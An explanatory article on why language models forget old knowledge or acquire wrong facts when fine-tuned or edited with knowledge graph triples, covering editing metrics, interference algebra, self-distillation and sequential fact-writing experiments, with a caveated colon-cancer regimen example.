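# Catastrophic forgetting and erroneous edits when large language models are updated with knowledge graph facts

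## What does it mean to write a knowledge graph fact into a language model?

Updating a language model with knowledge graph facts means changing a trained model so that its answers agree with a new or corrected entry in a structured database. A language model learns its facts from text during a training run that ends on some date, and repeating the whole run for every correction costs far too much. However, a database and a language model store facts very differently, so a change that takes one line in the database can damage the model.

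### A fact in a graph

In *Knowledge Graphs*, Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) define a knowledge graph broadly, as a graph of data whose nodes represent entities and whose edges, the labelled links between nodes, represent relations, though they concede that the definition is contentious. One of their examples is that Santiago is the capital of Chile. This fact is a single edge in a graph, and it can be written as the triple (Santiago, capital of, Chile), which has a subject, a relation and an object. Volunteers maintain Wikidata, a knowledge graph of general facts. Many companies run private graphs, and medicine has specialised ones.

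*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark drawn from a curated database of cancer treatments. In one example record, the regimen FULV (fluorouracil plus leucovorin) is inferior to IFL (the same two drugs plus irinotecan) as adjuvant treatment for colon cancer, meaning treatment added after surgery. The comparison is based on disease-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer returning.

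Written as a bare triple, this comparison becomes (FULV, inferior to, IFL), which omits the disease, the treatment setting and the outcome measure. Hogan and colleagues describe the same problem with air routes. An edge labelled "flight" between two cities cannot also name the airline, so they add a node for the flight and link it to the cities and the airline. The comparison can likewise have its own node, linked to both regimens, colon cancer, the adjuvant setting and disease-free survival. One more edge records the result, so the fact that changes with the evidence is again an ordinary triple, (this comparison, result, inferior).

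The example is not medical advice. Saltz, Niedzwiecki and colleagues (2007), in *Irinotecan fluorouracil plus leucovorin is not superior to fluorouracil plus leucovorin alone*, randomly assigned 1,264 patients with stage III colon cancer to fluorouracil plus leucovorin, with or without irinotecan. They found no difference in disease-free or overall survival, and the irinotecan group suffered more toxicity, some of it lethal. Papadimitriou, Papakostas and colleagues (2011), in *A randomized phase III trial of adjuvant chemotherapy with irinotecan*, studied 873 patients with stage II or III disease. After three years, 78% were alive and free of disease with irinotecan and 76% without it, which is not a significant difference. Based on these two trials, the right label would be "no difference". The example is still useful, partly because it shows that a model can learn a record perfectly and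 still be wrong.

### A fact in the weights

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers of two alternating kinds. An attention layer lets each position draw on the others, by taking a weighted sum of vectors computed from them, so that the vector at "IFL" can pick up something from "FULV" and "colon cancer" earlier in the sentence. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately and adds information that depends on the layer's own stored numbers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, write it as

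$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = \mathrm{GELU}(h W_1)\, W_2,$$

where $h$ is the incoming vector, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are large tables of numbers, and GELU is a fixed function that contains nothing learned. After the last layer the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Choosing a token, appending it and running the model again produces an answer of any length.

The numbers in tables such as $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the model's weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and they hold whatever the model has learned. There are billions of weights, and no single one is the entry for FULV. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) describes a model's knowledge as "stored non-locally across a large number of parameters".

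To correct the graph, an editor replaces "no difference" with "inferior" on one edge and leaves every other edge unchanged. If the graph also has a rule that "inferior to" and "superior to" are opposites, software can derive that IFL is superior to FULV without anyone entering it. A language model doesn't store the fact in a single place that an editor could overwrite. The weights that contribute to its answer about FULV also contribute to other answers, and no rule applies the correction to the reversed question of how IFL compares with FULV.

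A graph embedding is a third kind of object that is easy to confuse with the other two. It is a separate model, trained on the graph itself, that scores candidate triples using a learned vector for each entity and relation. Researchers edit graph embeddings too, as in *When Successful Knowledge Graph Edits Displace Correct Answers* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), but that is different from updating a language model.

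### From triple to training example

A language model takes in text, so the triple has to be put into words. The simplest way is to write a plain sentence, such as "FULV is inferior to IFL as adjuvant treatment for colon cancer, in terms of disease-free survival." The other common way is to write a question with a short answer. Thede and colleagues worked with a clinician to design fixed templates for such questions. Each template names two treatments, a disease, a setting and an outcome measure, and asks for one of three answers: superior, inferior or no difference.

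Wang and colleagues write an edit as $(s, r, o \rightarrow o^*)$, where the subject $s$ and relation $r$ stay fixed and a new object $o^*$ replaces the old object $o$. The subject and relation form the question, and the new object is the wanted answer. "Who is the president of the USA?" fits this pattern directly. The cancer example fits only if the comparison is made its own node, because the edit changes the verdict on a pair of treatments and the question has to name both.

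The model then trains on the example by next-token prediction. Suppose that, after reading the question, the model gives "inferior" a probability of 0.1. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 2.3. The training program calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. When the probability reaches 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and the model will normally answer "inferior". The loss is calculated from this question alone, so the procedure does not take into account how the model answers other questions.

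There are three main routes by which an update can reach the model's answers.

- **Fine-tuning** is further training of an already trained model on new examples, in the way just described. A popular economical version, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices (hence "low-rank").
- **Knowledge editing** changes what a model says about chosen facts without retraining it. Some methods calculate a targeted change to the model's own weights, which is weight editing. Others leave those weights alone and attach a memory of corrections.
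- **Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)** looks up relevant text or triples and places them in the prompt before the model answers. The sentence about FULV simply appears above the user's question.

The distinction between editing and RAG is unclear, since an editing method with a memory also looks things up. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but treat RAG separately because it does not update the knowledge inside the model.

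### Two ways for an update to go wrong

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier knowledge or ability caused by later training or editing. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on several hundred new treatment comparisons, including ours. The model might then answer the FULV question as intended but no longer be able to list the drugs in regimens it used to describe correctly. Or it might answer "inferior" when a doctor asks for a dosing schedule, because fine-tuning has made it tend to give one-word replies.

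An erroneous edit is an update that leaves the model with a wrong fact, at the target or elsewhere. At the target, the model might answer that FULV is inferior to IFL and, when the question is reversed, that IFL is inferior to FULV. Elsewhere, the change might attach "inferior" to FULV in general, so that the model ranks FULV below surgery without chemotherapy. That error would be dangerous because studies in the mid-1990s had established fluorouracil plus leucovorin as a standard treatment after surgery, as Papadimitriou and colleagues recount. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a less serious example, in which an edit moves the Louvre from Paris to London and the model then also produces "London" in unrelated contexts.

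Catastrophic forgetting and erroneous edits overlap. A model that has lost a fact usually still gives an answer, and if that answer is false, the same event is both forgetting and an unintended error. The two still need separate names, because a model can acquire a single error while keeping its general abilities.

### Four measures

Researchers mostly judge an update by four measures. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, give formal definitions of the first three and introduced the fourth. Let $f_\theta$ be the model before the edit and $f_{\theta_e}$ the model after it, and let the edit consist of a question $x_e$ and a new answer $y_e$. Ideally

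$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \text{ is within the scope of the edit,} \\ f_\theta(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is outside it.} \end{cases}$$

Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer to $x_e$. Generalisation is how often it gives that answer to rewordings of $x_e$. Locality is how far its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Portability is how often it draws the right consequences from the new fact. The tests could look like this for the running example.

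| Measure | Test question | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | On disease-free survival, how does FULV compare with IFL as adjuvant treatment for colon cancer? | Inferior |
| Generalisation | Judged by time without relapse after colon cancer surgery, is FULV better than IFL, worse, or about the same? | Worse |
| Locality | Does adding irinotecan to fluorouracil and leucovorin lengthen survival in metastatic colorectal cancer? | Whatever the model answered before the edit |
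| Portability | On disease-free survival, how does IFL compare with FULV as adjuvant treatment for colon cancer? | Superior |

Yao and colleagues propose three portability tests. One reverses the relation. Another replaces the subject with an alias, here "5-FU and leucovorin" for FULV. The third requires one further step of reasoning. For example, determining whether the better of the two regimens contains irinotecan requires both the new fact and the composition of IFL.

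An editing method can score well on reliability and generalisation but badly on locality. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned selected layers of GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on CounterFact, a standard set of editing tests. Reliability was 99.9% and generalisation 97.5%, but locality was 1.0%. The model gave the new answer nearly every time, but nearly all the unrelated answers in the test also changed. Accumulated edits cannot explain these results, because the researchers restored the original model before making each new edit.

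Reliability measures agreement with the editor's answer, and locality measures agreement with the old model. Neither measures whether an answer is true, which matters in medicine. A model that was wrong about metastatic disease before the edit passes the locality test if it is still wrong in the same way afterwards. And if Saltz and colleagues are right that the two regimens give equal survival, a model that passed all four tests in the table would still be wrong about FULV, and the edit would be erroneous.

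The scope of an edit is also partly a matter of judgement. The wording of the record alone implies that IFL must now be superior to FULV on disease-free survival, but whether the model should start recommending IFL is a judgement, because the record covers only one measure and a doctor would also weigh toxicity.

### Where the two problems come from

Editing is the younger field. In 2020, Sinitsin and colleagues proposed training models from the outset so that later corrections would take only a few steps. The same year, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on altered facts while limiting how far the weights could move. De Cao and colleagues, who defined knowledge editing as a task with its own measures, criticized both approaches. They argued that the first requires computationally demanding special training, and that limiting weight changes is not enough because even a minimal change can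 produce completely different outputs for many inputs. Their KnowledgeEditor trains a second network to calculate the weight change for a given fact, constrained to keep the model's output probabilities on other inputs close to their original values. In their demonstration, a question-answering model gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. After the edit, it answered "Windhoek", even when the question was reworded, and its other answers stayed the same. The method did not work well on larger models. On GPT-J, Yao and colleagues measured its reliability at 6.6% on one standard set of tests and 13.4% on another.

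Research on catastrophic forgetting goes back to 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network some arithmetic. French (1999) recounts the experiment in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network trained on the 17 single-digit sums that involve adding one until it got them all right, then trained on the 17 that involve adding two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums had dropped from 100% to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth the network got none of the old sums right. By contrast, in an older experiment that French describes, people who learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, forgot the first pairs only gradually.

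Later researchers found that some of the loss was shallower than it looked, because a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often, though not always, relearn the old material very quickly. The problem persisted beyond the small networks of the 1980s, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost completely lacking the ability to learn continually. McCloskey and Cohen, like Roger Ratcliff, who reported the same effect soon afterwards, suspected that networks forget because all their knowledge shares a single set of weights, which also allows them to generalise.

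## Why does learning new facts make a model forget old ones?

McCloskey and Cohen suspected that shared weights cause forgetting. With some simple algebra, we can use this idea to predict which old facts a model is most likely to forget, and several experiments from 2026 test that prediction on language models.

### A layer as an associative memory

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that a transformer's feed-forward layers work as memories, each comparing the incoming vector with many stored patterns and returning a mixture of the vectors attached to the patterns that match. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the editing method MEMIT, uses a simpler picture in which the layer's second weight matrix, $W$, turns keys into values. A key $k$ is an input vector that identifies a subject, such as FULV, and the value $v$ is an output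 vector that encodes what the model has stored about that subject. The layer holds a fact if $Wk$ is close to $v$.

Suppose that $W$ already holds many facts and an editor wants to add one more, with key $k^*$ and value $v^*$. At present the layer returns $Wk^*$, so its error is $v^* - Wk^*$. The smallest change to $W$ that removes the error is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,k^{*\top}}{k^{*\top}k^*}.$$

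Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k^*$ confirms this, because the factor $k^{*\top}k^*$ cancels and leaves only the error. Training on only this fact with a squared-error loss ends at the same matrix, since every step adds a multiple of the error times $k^{*\top}$.

Now give the updated layer an old key $k$. It returns

$$(W + \Delta)\,k = Wk + (v^* - Wk^*)\,\frac{k^{*\top}k}{k^{*\top}k^*}.$$

The fraction at the end is the overlap between the two keys. For keys of length one, it is the cosine of the angle between them. An old key at right angles to the new one has zero overlap, so its output stays the same. The larger the overlap, the more the new fact's correction changes the old key's output.

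A two-dimensional example shows how this destroys a fact. Let the first output coordinate count in favour of answer A and the second in favour of answer B, with the larger one winning. The layer holds a single old fact, with key $(1, 0)$ and value $(1, 0)$, so the answer is A:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new fact has key $(0.8, 0.6)$ and value $(0, 1)$, so its answer should be B. The layer returns $(0.8, 0)$ for this key, which leaves an error of $(-0.8, 1)$. Both keys have length one, and their overlap is $0.8$. The update therefore adds $0.8 \times (-0.8, 1) = (-0.64, 0.8)$ to the output for the old key, which goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.36, 0.8)$. The B component is now the larger one, so the layer answers B for the old key and the old fact is lost.

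If the new key is $(0.1, 0.995)$ instead, the overlap is only $0.1$ and the error is $(-0.1, 1)$. The old key now returns $(0.99, 0.1)$, so A still scores much higher.

But small overlaps can add up. Suppose ten new facts all have the answer B, and their keys are at right angles to one another but each overlap the old key by $0.1$. (This requires more than two input dimensions.) Each fact moves the old output by $(-0.01, 0.1)$, so after all ten the output is $(0.9, 1.0)$, which is closer to B than to the old answer, and the old fact is lost.

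A layer with $d$ inputs has room for only $d$ keys at right angles to each other, so if it stores more than $d$ facts, some of their keys must overlap. Overlap is also useful, because a memory without it would protect old facts perfectly but could not generalise. A reworded question about FULV produces a key close to the original one, so the same formula carries the new answer over to it.

The amount of interference also depends on the update rule. Dowling, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Memory by Design*, derive the same ratio for layers that store associations while reading a text. They then propose a rule that, unlike standard fine-tuning, tracks which directions earlier facts have already fixed and steers new changes away from them. In their illustration, two keys overlap by about 0.77, but a write at one key changes the other's output only about a quarter as much as its own.

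A transformer has many layers, and training changes the keys as well as $W$. The formula therefore suggests which facts are at risk, but it can't be used to predict how many a real model will forget.

### Forgetting in trained models

Much of the later work builds on an experiment in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024). They turned Wikidata triples into questions and sorted them by how well the model PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, each time taking the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If the correct answer never appeared, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different proportions of unknown facts.

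The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when performance on separate test questions peaked, the unknown facts did no harm, mostly because the model hadn't learned them yet. After 50 passes it had learned all the facts, and the damage was large. On test questions that the original model had answered reliably, a version trained only on unknown facts scored 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes.

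Across all the runs, a straight line described the relationship well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the training set and the two $N$s count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Learning unknown facts cost about as much accuracy as learning known ones gained.

Gekhman and colleagues suggested that training a model on answers it has no basis for might teach it to produce baseless answers in general, which they call hallucination. Two findings support this. Accuracy also fell on types of relation that were absent from the training data, although the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller there, at −3.0. And when the researchers replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model did answer no longer declined with longer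 training. This replacement doesn't help someone who wants to add facts, because the model never sees the new facts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment to test the habit explanation. Their main model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. The training set contained 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and the test set contained other facts with the same relations that the model had reliably answered before training. Accuracy on the test set peaked at 93% within the first two passes through the training data, while the model was learning the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. This drop did not occur when the researchers left the unknown facts out of training.

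They also trained only some of the weights and froze the rest.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts in the training set | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, without new facts | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

When only the attention layers were trained, the model kept its old facts because it learned almost none of the new ones, so the result does not show that this is a safe way to update a model. Training smaller groups of weights led to the same trade-off. When one part of the feed-forward layers was trained, the model learned 24% of the new facts and kept 88% of the held-out ones. Training only the attention layers could still suit someone who wants to teach a format and no facts. But the larger models that Kaplan and colleagues tried,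 which have seven and eight billion weights, kept their old facts only when training was limited to one matrix inside the attention layers.

The model did worse on facts it had only half known, where it had previously answered correctly under some prompts but not others. Its accuracy on these questions fell from about 64% to 43%.

### Habit, capacity or interference?

Kaplan and colleagues consider three explanations. The habit explanation, which they call behavioural, is the one just described. The capacity explanation is that the model has limited room, so new facts push old ones out. The interference explanation, illustrated by the two-dimensional example, is that new facts damage old ones when their internal representations overlap.

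To separate them, the researchers invented places and randomly assigned each one a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), while others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds used the same question, possible answers and training procedure. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million.

The model learned all the facts of both kinds, but training on a million name-like places lowered its score on held-out facts by 39 points, while training on a million random identifiers lowered it by no more than about 4. This counts against two explanations. If the model were learning a habit of baseless answering, both kinds of name should do equal harm, because the model knows nothing about either. If it were running out of room, both should do more harm as the number of facts grows.

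The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of an invented name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal vectors for each kind of name were to its vectors for real cities. They then trained the model on 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Fall on held-out facts |
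|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for interference, because the similarity existed before training and predicted the order of the damage. It's less conclusive about the size of the damage. Random identifiers did very little harm, even though their similarity to real cities was still 0.45, which is a large overlap in the simple formula. Kaplan and colleagues say their theory predicts only the order.

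Capacity can still matter, however. Choosing among roughly 200 countries takes fewer than eight bits, so a million of these facts come to about eight million bits. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical capacity of a language model at 2 to 4 bits per weight, which is at least three billion bits for a model of this size. The experiment therefore shows that this model had room to spare for a million short facts. Marek and colleagues deliberately filled a much smaller model, with six million weights, by training it on 17,000 tokens per weight. When they then taught it more Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English.

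The habit explanation may still be partly right. The invented places all involved one relation, so they can't explain why Gekhman and colleagues saw accuracy fall on relations that were missing from the training data. But a general habit of guessing can't explain the gap between Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee, which is most of the damage in this experiment.

Kaplan and colleagues extend the algebra of the single layer to many new facts. Let $m$ be the margin by which an old answer beats its nearest rival, $\eta$ the learning rate (the size of each training step), $d$ the length of the keys, and $S$ the sum of the squared overlaps between the old key and all the new ones. Then approximately

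$$\Pr[\text{forget}] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right),$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function. Forgetting becomes more likely as $S$ grows, and $S$ grows with both the number of new facts and how much they resemble the old one. This fits the results for invented places, and it implies that the danger builds up over a stream of updates. A small margin also makes forgetting more likely, which fits the heavier losses among half-known facts. If the same holds in medicine, several hundred new treatment comparisons would mainly endanger what the model knows about similar regimens.

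### Self-distillation

If interference is the cause, a remedy should target the way the outputs for old facts shift. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a frozen copy of the model acts as a teacher for the copy in training, the student. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts only, so that it learned the question format, and froze that version as the teacher. Training then continued on the full set with the loss

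$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The temperature $\tau$ makes the distributions flatter or sharper by dividing the scores before the model turns them into probabilities. The researchers used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

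The model can still learn new facts under the penalty, even though the teacher doesn't know them. In the FULV example, suppose the teacher gives "no difference" a probability of 0.7, "superior" 0.2 and "inferior" 0.1, and the new record's answer is "inferior". Ordinary training keeps pushing "inferior" towards 1 and the other two towards 0. With $\lambda = 1$ and, for simplicity, $\tau = 1$, the combined loss is lowest halfway between the teacher's probabilities and the new label, where "inferior" has 0.55, "no difference" 0.35 and "superior" 0.10. At that point "inferior" is the most likely answer, the other two keep their old ratio, and training no longer changes the probabilities.

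With self-distillation, accuracy on held-out facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93.4% of the new facts. Kaplan and colleagues compared self-distillation with methods that restrict changes to the weights, using the best setting they found for each.

| Method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
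| Weight decay (pulls weights towards zero) | 90.9% | 80.4% |
| Penalty on distance from the earlier weights | 94.9% | 80.9% |
| EWC (penalises changes to weights judged important) | 94.8% | 82.6% |
| LoRA | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Strengthening the weight penalties didn't solve the problem. With a stronger penalty, EWC (elastic weight consolidation) kept 86.9% of the held-out facts, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new ones. EWC was also at a disadvantage because it normally uses the old training data to estimate how important each weight is. The researchers didn't have the pretraining data, so they used a sample of known facts instead.

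In the two-dimensional example, a penalty on the size of the weight update treats a destructive update and a nearly harmless one almost alike. The update for the new key $(0.8, 0.6)$ destroys the old fact and has a size of about 1.28 (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The update for $(0.1, 0.995)$ barely moves the old fact and has a size of about 1.00. The KL penalty instead acts on the outputs, where the damage appears.

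However, the penalty applies only to questions in the training set, so it isn't obvious why it should protect other facts. Kaplan and colleagues argue that held-out subjects have internal representations similar to those of the training subjects, so keeping outputs stable for the training subjects also keeps them stable for the held-out ones. Two further tests support this. Ordinary training on 10,000 name-like places moved the vectors of held-out places by about 11% in cosine distance, while self-distillation and training on random identifiers each moved them by about 5%. Applying the penalty to only the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position also worked nearly as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

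Marek and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They had the model generate text freely before fine-tuning, then penalised any change in its predictions on that text while it learned mathematics or a hardware description language. This almost eliminated forgetting, as long as the model had spare capacity. In their mathematics test, a model trained with LoRA learned less and forgot more than one trained with full fine-tuning. This conflicts with the small benefit in the table above, but neither result supports relying on LoRA to prevent forgetting.

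### Where old and new facts pull in opposite directions

A gradient lists, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Comparing the gradients of old and new facts gives another way to see which old facts are in danger. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, start from the effect of one small training step on the loss for old facts:

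$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and training on the new facts also helps the old ones, but if they conflict, the loss on the old facts rises. In the single-layer memory with squared error, this product equals the overlap of the two keys multiplied by the product of the two errors. Overlapping keys are therefore harmful when the old and new facts require opposite changes to the output.

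Yang and colleagues tested this on five models with one to seven billion weights and four sets of multiple-choice questions. They trained each model on the questions it had answered wrongly and checked which of its correct answers it lost. Among the correct answers whose gradients opposed those of the new answers, they compared the most strongly opposed third with the least opposed third. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 36.0% of the first group and 0.9% of the second on MMLU, a broad academic exam. Most other combinations of model and question set showed a similarly wide gap. One exception was LLaMA 3.2 3B, which lost 12.6% and 11.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

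Yang and colleagues then found that, in most cases, between half and three quarters of the individual weights had gradients of opposite sign for old and new facts. Their method freezes these weights and trains only the rest. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B on MedQA, ordinary fine-tuning taught the model 191 new answers but made it forget 264 of the 568 it had previously got right. Their method taught it 193 new answers without making it forget any of the old ones.

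That zero understates forgetting, because the researchers measured it on the same old questions they used to decide which weights to freeze. In a fairer test, they chose the weights using some of the old questions and measured forgetting on the rest. On MedQA, the model then lost 11.6% of its correct answers, compared with 50.4% under ordinary fine-tuning. This is still a large improvement, but the method needs a good sample of what the model already knows. The model also answered with only an option label, so some of the conflict may concern which label it tends to choose rather than medical knowledge.

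Earlier gradients can also cause forgetting. Most training programs use momentum, which adds a fading average of earlier gradients to each step. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) found that this average can reduce the probability of old answers even when the current gradient would protect them. Most of the harm came from older gradients of the new task. Yang and colleagues' method can account for this by comparing the old facts' gradient with the whole step, including momentum.

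Corrections to a knowledge graph may be riskier than additions. Gekhman and Kaplan used facts that were new to the models, but a correction often contradicts an answer that a model gives with high confidence. According to *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), such examples produce especially large gradients, and the resulting updates can overwrite general representations. If a model confidently answers "no difference" about FULV and IFL, training it to answer "inferior" could do more damage than teaching it about a regimen that is new to it.

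### Forgotten or only hidden?

A model that answers wrongly after training may still store the old fact. *Key-value memory in the brain* (2025) reviews a theorem that a linear layer trained by gradient descent is equivalent to a memory that stores every training input and the layer's error on it. Such a layer keeps information about all its training inputs but can still fail to retrieve it.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on invented biographies in two groups, A and B, whose facts had different sets of possible answers. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came only from group B's set. Recall of group A collapsed almost at once, partly recovered as training continued, and then declined slowly. The model saw no group A biographies during fine-tuning, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse.

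The explanation resembles the earlier example of ten new facts with the answer B. The questions all have a similar form, so their keys share a common component. The new answers all lie in the same region, so the early updates push every old fact towards that region. This shared shift hides the old answers but leaves the facts distinct from one another. Transformers also contain normalisation steps, which rescale each vector to a standard length, so a large shared shift shrinks the part of the vector that identifies the individual fact. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, and training reverses it. The slow decline at the end comes instead from the changes specific to each fact, which keep accumulating. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the model's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

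Kaplan and colleagues found that the choice of answers for their invented places made almost no difference, which may seem to contradict this. Timing could explain how both results hold. The countries were random, so the model could not infer them from the names, and any shared shift should largely have reversed by the time the model had learned them all.

Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model, and tracked its recall of general facts it already knew. When the new facts were random details about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered, as before. When the new facts linked real products to their manufacturers, recall kept falling and never recovered. The researchers think this is because the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful and training never removes it. Removing one dominant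 direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, but the model also lost some of the new ones. The researchers tested only one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new fact also differ in other ways.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split in transformers trained on an artificial grammar. Fine-tuning quickly suppressed the old behaviour, but the representations behind it deteriorated only after much longer training.

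Knowledge graph facts are more like the products than the invented people, since the name of a regimen often gives some information about its drugs and how they compare. After a model is fine-tuned on such facts, more training may therefore not bring the old ones back, even if they are still in the model.

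## Can facts be added one after another by fine-tuning?

The experiments described so far taught a model all its new facts in one batch. A knowledge graph usually changes a few triples at a time, so keeping a model current takes many small rounds of training, each starting from weights changed by earlier rounds. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this by writing twenty facts into a model one at a time.

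### Twenty facts in a row

The facts were invented, and most contradict common knowledge. One is that "Zorvathine" is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. Each fact came with five types of test questions, which the model never saw in training.

| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | What is Zorvathine's phase behaviour? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to Zorvathine when it is colder than −10 °C? | It melts |
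| Application | How could someone turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Would a Zorvathine vessel stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | How does Zorvathine differ from ordinary metals when it cools? | It melts |

Strict grading accepts only the conclusion the question asks for, while lenient grading also accepts an answer that just states the fact. If the model answers the vessel question by saying that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, it passes under lenient grading but fails under strict grading. The difference between the two scores, called the accuracy gap, shows how often a model can recite a fact but not use it.

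The main model was Qwen3-4B, which has four billion weights. For each fact, the researchers trained a new LoRA addition and merged it into the weights before starting on the next fact. They compared two kinds of training data. Repeated-statement training repeats the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied-example training uses 24 different texts about the fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, a consequence in an everyday situation, and a contrast with the common belief the fact contradicts.

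After a single write, the accuracy gap was 26 to 28 points with repeated statements and 3 to 4 points with varied examples. Training eight times as long on the repeated statement did not consistently improve accuracy on the harder questions. In a separate test, 24 different prompts that only restated the fact cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, so the benefit of varied examples did not come only from revealing the conclusions.

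The difference became much larger over the whole sequence. After the twentieth write, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts when every fact had been trained as a repeated statement, and 46% when every fact had been trained with varied examples. (These figures use strict grading and exclude the counterfactual questions.) On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

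This matters for knowledge graphs because the easiest way to turn a triple into text is with a fixed template. A template produces one or two sentences per triple, so training on them is close to training on repeated statements.

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, found the same need for variety with real text. They trained Llama-2-7B on 117 news articles published after its training data ended, all in one batch, and tested it with 468 questions about them. Training on the articles alone helped only a little, but accuracy rose steadily as they added up to 40 rephrased versions of each article. With the best mixture of styles, accuracy came within a few points of what the model achieved when given the right article to read. That mixture included generated questions and answers, which may have resembled the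 test questions, and the gain was smaller without them. Plain paraphrases written by Llama-2-7B itself worked about as well as those written by the much stronger GPT-4o, so the variety need not come from a better model.

Training on more text can also weaken a model's general ability. Llama-2-7B's average score on seven tests of general ability rose slightly with the first few rephrasings but tended to fall as the amount of training text grew. Retrieval lowered the score more than most of the training methods did, but the retriever placed news text above every question, including those unrelated to the news.

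### Teaching a fact by distillation

O'Neill and colleagues also tried using distillation to add new facts rather than to protect old answers. The teacher model has the new fact in its prompt, and the student learns to give the same next-token probabilities without having the fact in its own prompt.

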